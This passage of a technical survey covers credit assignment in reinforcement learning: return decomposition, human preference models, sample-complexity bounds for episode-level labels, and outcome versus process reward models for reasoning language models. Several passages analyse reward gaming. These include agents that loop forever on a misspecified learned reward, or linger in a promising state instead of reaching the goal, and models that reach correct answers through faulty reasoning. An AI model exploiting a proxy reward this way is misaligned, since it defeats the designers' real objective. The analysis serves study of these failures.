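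These rewards are the coin-tossing agent's advantages, meaning how much better each action is than that agent's average in the same state. In the A-then-B data, the prediction jumps as soon as A occurs, because B is certain to follow, so RUDDER gives A all the credit. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than standard temporal-difference methods. It also improved a PPO baseline on Atari games, most clearly those where rewards come late.

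Randomized return decomposition, which Zhizhou Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, goes back to the squared loss but evaluates it on a random subset of steps. If the subset has K of the H steps, the method multiplies the subset's summed reward by H/K and compares the result with the full return. This reduces the computation needed for long episodes. The estimate of the sum is right on average, but its variance adds to the expected squared error, so the loss is biased.

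In an episode of four steps with a return of 1, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 fit the return exactly. With random subsets of two steps, the scaled sum of these rewards is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is 1. Rewards of ¼ on every step give a scaled sum of 1 for any subset and a loss of 0. With subsets of a single step, the average loss for the first set of rewards rises to 3. The method is therefore biased towards rewards that are spread evenly over an episode, and the bias is stronger when the subsets are small. It would split the credit equally between A and B. One can subtract an estimate of the variance to remove the bias, but some even spreading may be useful as regularisation when data are scarce.

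Randomized return decomposition outperformed RUDDER and other earlier methods on simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of the episode. In 2023, Yudi Zhang and colleagues reported further gains with generative return decomposition, a method that also learns which parts of the state cause the reward.

In 2024, Alex Chan and colleagues proposed dividing a language model's reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token contributed to that model's representation of the answer. If an answer scores 2 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The total stays the same, and the method needs almost no extra computation because the reward model already produces the weights. Training was faster and more stable than with one reward at the end. But a token could receive a high attention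 weight for reasons unrelated to its effect on the score. GRPO, now a common way to train reasoning models, gives every token of an answer the same credit instead of redistributing the reward.

The loss itself can also use attention. In Preference Transformer, a 2023 method that Yu and colleagues describe, a clip's score is a weighted sum of its per-step rewards, and a bidirectional attention layer computes the weights. A few critical moments can therefore determine which clip is preferred, as they may when a person compares clips. A later variant by Verma and Metcalf takes the weights from a model trained to predict the environment's next state.

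### Do people judge reward or regret?

A clip that ends after A but before B would show which of them earns the reward, provided people judge only what happens in the clip. But someone who knows that B usually comes next may prefer the clip with A because they expect B to follow.

Knox and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that people judge regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a deterministic task, it is

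regret = V*(first state) − (sum of the clip's rewards + V*(last state)),

where V* is the best return still available from a state. This equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages along the clip. In a grid where each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, take one clip with two steps towards the goal and another with two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

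To test this, the researchers taught people the rules and rewards of a game in which a van makes a delivery on a grid, then asked them to compare short routes. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which means the models typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted better but left much of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

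The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. These results come from one small game with deterministic rules, and people knew its rewards in advance.

The two models make the same predictions for whole episodes that start in the same state and terminate, at least when the dynamics are deterministic, because the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. The dispute is therefore about clips. Clips are usually preferred because they are thought to assign credit more precisely, but whether they do depends on how the dispute is resolved.

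Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that regret assumes people know the environment well. A person might wrongly believe that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure, and so prefer clips in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that fits the regret model using the correct map can explain this preference only by a large reward on the left. Their alternative adds the summed reward to the person's own estimate of what will follow, and learns the two as separate functions. The mistaken belief then affects the estimate but not the reward. The model also recovers a suitable reward from people who judge summed reward alone, since the estimate can be zero.

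*SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model that falls between summed reward and regret. The model includes a form of an action's long-term value but requires the evaluator to know less than the regret model does. *SP3O* trains a policy without a separate reward model.

The answer may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people the summed reward of each clip and others its regret. Each group's choices shifted towards the measure it saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply either rule also worked, but only the summed-reward rule carried over to a different game. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar setting. Their results make it unlikely that one formula describes human preferences everywhere.

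### When the fitted reward is an advantage

Both models score a clip by summing one number per step, so the same training code can fit either. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge clips by regret, the function that researchers call a reward estimates the optimal advantage.

An exact optimal advantage is a convenient reward. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the agent can act optimally by taking the highest-scoring action, without planning ahead. The choice of discount factor no longer matters. This might explain why training on summed rewards has worked so well even though summed rewards explain human choices poorly. Christiano and colleagues noticed something similar in 2017, when their agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly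 better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes before a success.

An estimated advantage is less convenient as a reward. If the best score in some states is slightly above 0, the agent may find a loop whose scores add up to a positive total and repeat it indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue. In only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids did treating the estimate as a reward give a different result from taking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Including steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of zero, moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem. Like AIRL's plain score, an advantage may mislead an agent when the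 environment changes.

The outcome can be far worse if the learned reward can depend only on the state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, assume that people compare single moves from the same state and consider future prospects. They prove that fitting summed rewards to enough of these choices produces a reward equal to each state's value, up to a constant, so an agent trained on it treats reaching a promising state as an end in itself.

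In their example, the agent can reach the goal only through an intermediate state, where each step has a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, the wait lasts about 1,000 steps, and the learned reward wrongly gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state. Under the learned reward, going to the goal and back earns about 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

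This is consistent with the milder finding about advantages, because an advantage subtracts the value of the agent's current state, so waiting in a promising state never earns a positive reward. A reward that depends only on the state cannot make this subtraction, so it rewards the agent at every step for staying in the same promising state. Restricting the reward to the state, which helped AIRL's rewards transfer, is therefore risky when the labels are comparisons that reflect people's expectations. Longer clips increase the share of true reward in the learned reward, but Marklund and colleagues show that even a small share of value can cause the failure in their example.

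### Per-token terms in direct preference optimisation

DPO also applies a Bradley-Terry loss to complete answers, but its implicit reward is a sum of terms, one for each token. Each term is a constant α times the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, where α sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. With α = 0.1, a token whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 contributes 0.07. DPO assumes that the ideal model maximises reward while staying close to the reference, and for that model each term is the token's soft advantage relative to the reference.

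In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write each token's reward as its log-ratio term plus β(s) − γβ(s'). Here β can be any function of the text so far, so the log-ratio terms don't determine the reward on their own. This is potential shaping, so without discounting the β terms cancel when two complete answers to the same question are compared, and DPO can ignore them. They no longer cancel when people or programs compare unfinished lines of reasoning, because the two texts end in different states. Kim and colleagues use regret to score such partial answers and report consistent gains on mathematics problems and human preference data.

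DPO's token terms are less arbitrary than the rewards in the A-then-B example, because a model's next-token probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes A half the time and follows it with B 99% of the time. The probability of B after A can rise only from 99% to 100%, so B's log-ratio cannot exceed about 0.01, while A's can reach about 0.69. Nearly all the credit for making the pair more likely has to go to A, whichever token people liked.

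## How much data one label per episode costs

An episode label gives one number for the whole episode instead of one per step, so a learner that has only episode labels should need more episodes. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon H and the permitted error ε. The penalty for having only episode labels is a small power of H if the label is the sum of per-step rewards, but it can be exponential if the label combines the steps in another way. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

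### Two kinds of concentrability

Suppose that the recorded episodes have 20 steps and come from a policy that tosses a coin between two actions at every step. The learner wants to know how good a target policy is, which always takes one particular action at each step. Concentrability is the largest ratio between how often the target policy and the data policy visit the same thing:

- State-action concentrability, C_sa, compares visits to single state-action pairs. The target takes its preferred action every time and the data policy takes it half the time, so C_sa is 2.
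- Trajectory concentrability compares whole trajectories. The target always produces the same sequence of actions, and the data policy produces it once in 2²⁰ episodes, so the ratio is about a million. With 50 steps it is about 10¹⁵.

With step labels, the smaller ratio is enough because the learned reward is accurate on the state-action pairs in the data, and the target policy visits none of those pairs more than twice as often as the data policy does.

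Fitting episode labels makes only the predicted total accurate, so errors on individual steps that cancel in the recorded episodes may not cancel under a different policy. The obvious bound on the resulting error multiplies the squared error on the data by the trajectory concentrability, which grows exponentially for the same reason that the variance of trajectory weights does. Theorists therefore expected episode labels to require exponentially more data than step labels.

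### Why the errors stay small

Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller ratio is enough for episode labels too, if the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Let f(s, a) be the error of the learned reward on one pair and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Their change-of-measure lemma states that, up to logarithmic factors,

target policy's average of f(τ)² ≲ H³ × C_sa × data policy's average of f(τ)².

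For 50 steps and a C_sa of 2, the multiplier is 250,000 instead of 10¹⁵. The proof has three parts:

1. Pick a state and split the total error into the part before it and the part after it. Because the process is Markov, the two parts are independent once we know the state, so they cannot systematically cancel. If either part varied a lot between episodes that pass through the state, the total would vary a lot too.
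2. The total is small on the data. At any state that the data policy visits often, both parts must therefore be nearly constant. States where they vary are rare in the data, and C_sa limits how much more often the target policy visits them.
3. An episode that avoids these rare states has an accumulated error close to a fixed value at every step, whichever route it took. A single step can still have a large error, but only if later steps undo it, and they do so for the target policy as well.

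The coin-tossing data show how much the errors can grow. Suppose that at every step the learned reward is too high by δ for one action and too low by δ for the other. Under the data policy the signs are random, so the squared total error averages Hδ². A policy that always takes the overrated action has a total error of Hδ, whose square is H²δ². That is H times larger, or 20 times for 20 steps. In 2025 Yurun Yuan and colleagues tightened the multiplier in the limit on the square of the target policy's average error to H × C_sa. Here that multiplier is 40, twice the growth in this example.

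The lemma gives no guarantee for the earlier data in which B always followed A. A policy that does C after A uses a pair that never occurs in the data, so its concentrability is infinite.

Jia and colleagues apply the lemma to their least-squares fit of n total returns. If there are |R| candidate reward functions, the squared error on the data shrinks in proportion to log|R|/n. Multiplying by H³ × C_sa and taking the square root gives the error in a policy's estimated return:

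error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log|R| / n).

Reducing the error to at most ε therefore takes on the order of H³ × C_sa × log|R| / ε² episodes. This bound assumes the total return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The result has three main assumptions. The label must be a sum of per-step rewards (additivity), the candidate rewards must include the true one (realizability), and the data must cover the state-action pairs that the target policy visits (coverage). In the basic version, the data must cover every policy that the learner might choose. If the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it gives low estimates to whatever the data cover badly, the data need to cover only the best policy.

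### An extra factor of the horizon

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon H. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts from a random policy and repeats two steps. First, it looks for a reward and a value function that fit the data and make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data policy. Then it shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values. OPAC needs on the order of H⁴ × C_sa / ε² episodes, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. Tengyang Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 that the corresponding lower bound with step labels is H³/ε².

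These bounds use a different reward scale from Jia and colleagues. Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as H. If we divide all rewards by H and measure ε on the new scale, H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε². OPAC's bound is then better than Jia and colleagues' by a factor of H. The comparison is not exact, because after the division no step can be worth more than 1/H, while Jia and colleagues allow a single step to account for the whole return.

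In the task behind the lower bound, the agent moves through H states in a row whatever it does, so there are no dynamics to learn. At each state, one of two actions has a slightly higher average reward, and the learner has to find out which. The data policy chooses each action with equal probability, so C_sa is 2 and the data cover both actions at every state.

If an episode has ten steps, and at each step the better action has an average reward of 0.55 and the worse one 0.45, the return is between 4.5 and 5.5. Ren and Xie assume that the learner sees a random label whose average equals the return. In their construction the label is either 10 or 0, so an episode with a return of 5.2 gets a 10 with probability 0.52. Changing one action from worse to better raises this probability by one percentage point.

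The noise in the label accounts for much of the cost. The table shows roughly how many episodes it takes for the difference between one step's two actions to reach twice its standard error:

| Labels for each episode | Episodes, for ten steps | Growth with H and ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ten step labels, each 0 or 1 at random | 400 | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those ten labels | 4,000 | H³/ε² |
| A single label, 10 or 0 at random | 40,000 | H⁴/ε² |

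In the second row, the other nine steps add their noise to the step the learner is studying. In the third row, the label is much noisier than a sum would be. If the label were the exact return, a few dozen episodes would usually be enough to solve for every step's reward.

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H signals into one. The chain supports this, but it also shows that the amount of extra data depends on how the labels are made. Step labels need less data on the chain than their general lower bound of H³/ε², so that bound must come from harder tasks.

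### Outcomes that need every step to be right

Some outcomes are products of step labels rather than sums. A proof, for example, is valid only if every step is valid. In an example from *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, so an average attempt has 99 correct steps, but only 37% of attempts are correct throughout.

Ren and Xie apply this all-success label to the same chain, where one of the two actions at each step is right. The label is 1 if the agent took the right action at every step and 0 otherwise. The state-action concentrability is still 2, but the coin-tossing policy succeeds on average only once in 2^H episodes. For 20 steps, the chance of any success in a thousand episodes is about 0.1%, and each failure rules out only one of about a million possible action sequences. Ren and Xie prove that any learner with only such data needs on the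 order of 2^H episodes. With 20 steps, reducing the expected shortfall below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 episodes. With a label for each step, one episode would be enough, because learning that one action was wrong shows that the other was right.

The change-of-measure lemma fails here because the error is no longer a sum over steps. A learner that guesses the wrong sequence may be wrong about only two trajectories in a million, so its average error on the data is tiny. But one of those two is the only trajectory that the best policy produces.

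The problem remains if the state is redefined to record whether the agent has made a mistake. The label then becomes a sum of per-step rewards, because the last step can give a reward of 1 to an agent that has made none. But the data policy rarely reaches the last step without a mistake, so the state-action concentrability rises to 2^H. The corridor with eleven cells, for example, has an additive reward and a concentrability of 1,024.

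The exponential data requirement also depends on how bad the data policy is. A policy that takes the right action 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 36% of episodes. The trajectory concentrability of the best policy is then only 2.8, and even the older, cruder argument gives a good bound.

Ren and Xie also identify labels between these extremes that a learner can use efficiently. They define a coefficient that compares how much two candidate rewards differ on single steps with how much their predicted labels differ. On the chain with coin-tossing data, the coefficient is 1 when the label counts the right actions, and at least H × 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps, when the label is all-or-nothing. A version of OPAC works with a polynomial number of episodes if this coefficient and a second one, which measures the same loss of information during planning, are both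 small, and if the rule that combines the rewards has a suitable step-by-step form. The learner has to know this rule in advance.

### When the learner collects its own episodes

The results so far assume fixed data, but Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that chooses which episodes to collect and sees one label for each. Their bound depends on coverability, C_cov, which is the concentrability of the best possible data distribution. If returns lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov × H³ / ε² episodes, multiplied by a term for the size of the candidate classes. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step labels.

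The algorithm is optimistic, meaning it acts on the combination of reward function and value function that predicts the highest return among those that fit the data. If the prediction is wrong, the next episodes expose the error.

It would be simpler to fit the reward first, treat it as known, and then explore. That was safe with fixed data that already covered the relevant actions, but Chen and colleagues show that it can fail when the fitted reward decides which data come next. Their example has two steps and two candidate rewards. The first action makes no difference, and the returns depend on the second:

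| Second action | Return under the true reward | Return under the rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| a₂ | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

As long as the agent takes only a₂, both rewards fit every episode perfectly. If the algorithm fits the rival reward, a₂ looks like the better action, so the agent keeps taking it, never collects the episode that would reveal the mistake, and loses 0.01 per episode forever. Optimism about the value function does not help, because the algorithm takes the fitted rewards as given. If the agent instead chooses the reward and value functions together, the true reward predicts 0.40 and the rival only 0.39, so the agent eventually tries a₁.

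In a deterministic environment, the learner doesn't need a separate reward function. The reward of a step equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so a candidate value function already predicts the return of every episode. Chen and colleagues fit value functions directly to the returns, which also removes some of their technical assumptions.

An exponential gap can open up even with only two steps. In another of their tasks, the first action is to pick a direction from a large set of directions in d dimensions, and the second state records the choice. One direction in the set is the right one. Write x for the match between the chosen direction and the right one (the inner product of the two unit vectors). The expected rewards are:

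- First step: ⅓ × (1 + x + bonus), where the bonus is ⅓ for exactly the right direction and 0 for any other.
- Second step: ⅓ × (1 − x).

Each reward is a simple function of a linear score, so this is a generalized linear model. With step labels, the agent can see from the second reward how close it came, and it can find the right direction in about d²/ε² episodes. When the rewards are summed, x cancels, and the episode label is a success with probability 7/9 for the right direction and 2/3 for every other direction, however close it is to the right one. The agent therefore has to try the directions one by one, and in 100 dimensions the set can contain about 640 million of them.

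Additivity holds because this label is a sum, and realizability holds because the candidates include the true reward. Coverage fails because the coverability equals the number of directions. Step labels avoid the resulting data requirement by letting the agent generalise from one direction to the others, but the sum removes the information it would generalise from.

Realizability also rarely holds exactly in practice. Chen and colleagues allow each candidate class to miss the truth by a small amount, but this error can be multiplied by roughly C_cov × H² in the final policy. With a coverability of 2 and episodes of 20 steps, that is a factor of 800.

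### Labels for parts of an episode

Du and colleagues study labels for m equal segments of an episode. They measure regret, the total return the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy, and assume each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to large state spaces, where the reward is linear in d known features.

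If each label is the noisy sum of the rewards in its segment and the agent knows the dynamics, the best achievable regret is on the order of d × √(HK) for any m. A task where the first action fixes the reward of every later step shows why. The segment labels all measure the same quantity, and their sum is exactly the episode label, with the same noise.

This result concerns the hardest tasks of a given size, and other tasks can benefit from separate step labels. The ten-step chain needed 400 episodes with separate step labels, compared with 4,000 with only their sum.

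For yes-or-no labels, Du and colleagues assume that the probability of a thumbs-up is the sigmoid of the segment's total reward x, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The regret then contains a factor of exp(H × r_max / 2m). The lower bound of Liu and colleagues is proportional to this factor times √m. For 20 steps and r_max = 1, these are:

| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | exp(H × r_max / 2m) | The same, times √m |
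|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 210 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Average regret per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes. Splitting each episode into two segments therefore reduces the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by a factor of about 11,000 in this bound. Going from ten segments to twenty helps little.

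This happens because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the total reward is large. Suppose a good policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and one wrong action earns 0 instead. With one label for 20 steps, the total drops from 20 to 19, and the chance of a thumbs-down rises from about 2 in a billion to 6 in a billion, a change too small to detect with any realistic number of labels. With a label for every two steps, the total for the segment containing the wrong action drops from 2 to 1, and its chance of a thumbs-down rises from 12% to 27%.

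The amount of data needed can stay polynomial even when the label has only two values. The 10-or-0 label on the chain is an example, because the probability of a 10 rises linearly with the return and never flattens.

The same flatness affects comparisons between episodes, because the Bradley-Terry model is a sigmoid of the difference in return. Ren and Xie show that OPAC also works with comparisons and keeps the same power of H, "up to preference-model constants". Those constants also depend on the horizon: when returns can differ by as much as H and the model has its usual scale, the error bound for 20 steps includes a factor of about 31,000. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of returns, which they consider a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model. Pairs of episodes with similar returns are much more informative than the pairs in this worst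 case.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the learner can do better by choosing where to cut. In their bound, each segment contributes a term that grows exponentially with its length, so the longest segment contributes the most. Cutting 20 steps into 10 and 10 gives a factor of 210, while cutting them into 15 and 5 gives about 1,800. Equal segments are therefore best in this analysis, and adapting the cuts to the features of the visited states changes only logarithmic factors. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so a better way of cutting may still exist.

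### Long chains and missing coverage

The coverage assumption is demanding for language models. When a model writes token by token, the state is all the text so far, so the last state-action pair contains the complete answer. Jia and colleagues note that the two kinds of concentrability are then essentially the same, so their lemma no longer avoids the exponential factor. If training doubles the probability of each of an answer's 100 tokens, the ratio for that answer is 2¹⁰⁰. The polynomial bounds are more useful for a robot, whose position and speed can be the same after many different histories.

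Emadi studies a related difficulty in long processes where only the final result is visible, such as a semiconductor line or a chain of reasoning. Concentrability here grows exponentially with the horizon, so the setting falls outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues. Emadi assumes that what matters at each stage is an abstract state, such as the quality grade of a wafer or the meaning of a line of argument. Later stages blur the difference between good and bad states, because a good wafer and a bad one can end up with the same grade at the next stage. In the model, at most a fraction η of the information about a step survives each later stage, so at most η^k remains after k stages.

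The final results no longer show whether a step was good if it is further from the end than a distance called the critical horizon. For a line of 50 stages, Emadi takes η = 0.85, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers. The critical horizon is then about 47 stages, so the line needs at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90 it is 72 stages, and the final test is enough. Both figures fit the rule that the number of samples times the remaining signal must be at least 1. By this rule, ten times as many wafers would extend the first horizon by only 14 stages.

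Running several continuations from the same point has limited benefit because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, even an unlimited number of continuations gives no more information than ten independent ones. An intermediate check is more effective because the signal's decay starts over at the check. Emadi proves that equal spacing between checks is best for the hardest step if every stage blurs the signal equally, and that otherwise the checks should be closer together where the blurring is stronger. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the number of samples polynomial.

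If this fading leaves the results nearly the same after a good early step and a bad one, the choice between them hardly affects how often the current policy succeeds. The choice can matter much more once the later steps improve. For example, a model that always makes a mistake later in a proof gains little from a sound opening. A better model could finish the proof from that opening, but the weaker model's episodes contain almost no evidence of this.

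## Outcome and step-level rewards for language models

A reasoning language model writes a chain of steps before it answers, and this chain is its trajectory. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, so labelling an episode takes almost no effort. Labelling every step usually requires a person who understands the mathematics.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model for these chains. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question and a complete solution and returns the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct. Both are learned models, whereas a verifier is a program that checks the answer against the known one. A verifier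 can supply rewards during training, but unlike a reward model, it can't choose among candidate solutions to a new problem whose answer is unknown.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as the sum of the step scores. Summing the scores causes some of the problems described below.

### The first comparisons

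Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. One version of the model imitated the written solutions in the dataset. Another saw only five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions, keeping those that reached the right answer or those that an ORM scored highest. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one:

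| Training | Picked by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions with the highest ORM score | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

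Training on final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as training on human solutions, with a few tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but the reasoning was worse. One solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer. The trace error rates are approximate because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the table would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

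The last row shows that outcome labels can improve the steps as well. The ORM was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. They also used reinforcement learning with each reward model, starting from the model trained to imitate human solutions. Training with the PRM gave 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% trace error, and training with the ORM gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so step labels brought no visible benefit there. But the PRM was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions and started from the ORM's parameters, so the two reward models were probably similar.

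Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, most of which had wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the PRM's top choice was right for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat the ORM at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

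The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which three reward models trained on identical solutions and the large PRM replaced the human labellers. The first model received a label for each step up to the first error. The second received one label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step. The third also received one label per solution, based only on whether the final answer was correct. Step labels produced the best model at every amount of data, and final-answer labels produced the worst. The gap between the two models trained on whole-solution labels comes from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the final-answer check marks as good. The rest of the advantage of step labels comes from showing where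 the error is.

The same experiment may explain why the 2022 study found so little difference. Reward models trained on a small number of step labels were about as good as those trained on a large number of outcome labels, and became better only as the number of step labels grew.

### Choosing among attempts at tool use

In a mathematical solution, one wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong too. An agent that searches the web or runs code can often recover from a bad step, so its step scores should be combined differently.

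Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) built *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 questions that require several dependent tool calls, such as a search followed by a calculation. They trained an ORM and a PRM on synthetic data labelled by GPT-4o, then used each to pick one of 30 attempts by a small Llama model. The PRM's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. When the attempts came from a fine-tuned version of the same model, the PRM reached 60.25%, 11 points ahead of the ORM.

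That lead depends on the rule for turning step scores into one score per attempt. Taking the highest step score gave the 60.25%. The average gave 25.74%, the minimum 23.68% and the product 23.06%, all of which would have put the PRM more than 20 points below the ORM. The researchers compared the rules on the benchmark itself, which favours the PRM somewhat. They explain that the average and the minimum penalise an attempt for a mistake even if the agent later corrects it, while the product favours short attempts. The highest score tended to fall on a late step, so the best rule was close to judging how well the attempt ended. For Lightman and colleagues, the choice hardly mattered, as the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%.

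The process reward model did best when it judged a whole step, including the result that the tool returned. Finer labels, which judged the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input separately, reduced accuracy from 60.25% to 49.48%. Leaving out the tool's result as well reduced it to 45.70%.

These comparisons favour step-level judges for choosing among finished attempts, provided the rule for combining step scores suits the task. Neither study used its step scores to train the model that wrote the attempts.

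### Step scores without step labels

Most recent PRMs learn from outcomes. Jia and colleagues point out that the terms ORM and PRM describe what a model evaluates, and that a PRM does not need step-labeled data.

The most direct way to score a step is with rollouts, which are fresh continuations from that point. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd and similar projects cut a solution after a step, have a model finish it several times, and score the step by the proportion of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 and two of eight after step 4, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and step 4 is probably a mistake. With eight continuations, each score has a standard error of about 0.15, so this method can detect a drop of this size but not a small one. Scoring every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

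The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. A strong model may correct a wrong step, which gives that step a high score, while a weak model may fail after a good one. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that rollouts are also impractical for robots, because nobody can return a robot and its surroundings to the same state many times.

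A variant scores each step by the change in the success probability, as RUDDER does with predicted returns. In this example, step 4 scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Implicit rewards, which Lifan Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid rollouts. A language model is trained as an ORM whose score for a solution is DPO's implicit reward, β times the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. Training fits this score to right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and each token's term then serves as its reward. In the ideal case, the term is the change in a soft value, β × log(average of exp(R/β)), where R is the score of the complete solution and the average is over the reference model's continuations. Suppose right solutions score 1 more than wrong ones and a step raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. With β = 1, the step's reward is 0.41, close to the change in probability. With β = 0.1, it is 0.11,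 or about β × log(0.6/0.2). When β is small, the reward therefore depends on the proportional improvement, and going from 1% to 3% is rewarded about as much as going from 20% to 60%.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead assumes that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, and jointly learns a score for each step and a weight for how much that step contributes to the predicted outcome. It outperformed other PRMs trained on final-answer labels across several tasks. The results on tool use suggest that the assumption would suit agents less well.

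*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TIPS, a method that needs no such rule. A language model reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only that prediction, so if checking the steps makes it more accurate, training reinforces the checking. Trained on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. This was higher than every trained PRM in the comparison, but lower than the older reasoning model o1-mini. TIPS deliberately uses the effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed by accident in their ORM, and its results are strong evidence that a model can learn to judge mathematical steps well without being trained on step labels.

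### Advantages preserve the goal, Q-values may not

A rollout score and a change in success probability can train a policy towards different goals, though they look similar. The rollout score is the proportion of continuations that succeed. It estimates a Q-value, which is the expected return after taking an action and then following a policy μ, here the model that writes the continuations. The change in success probability estimates μ's advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected return before the action.

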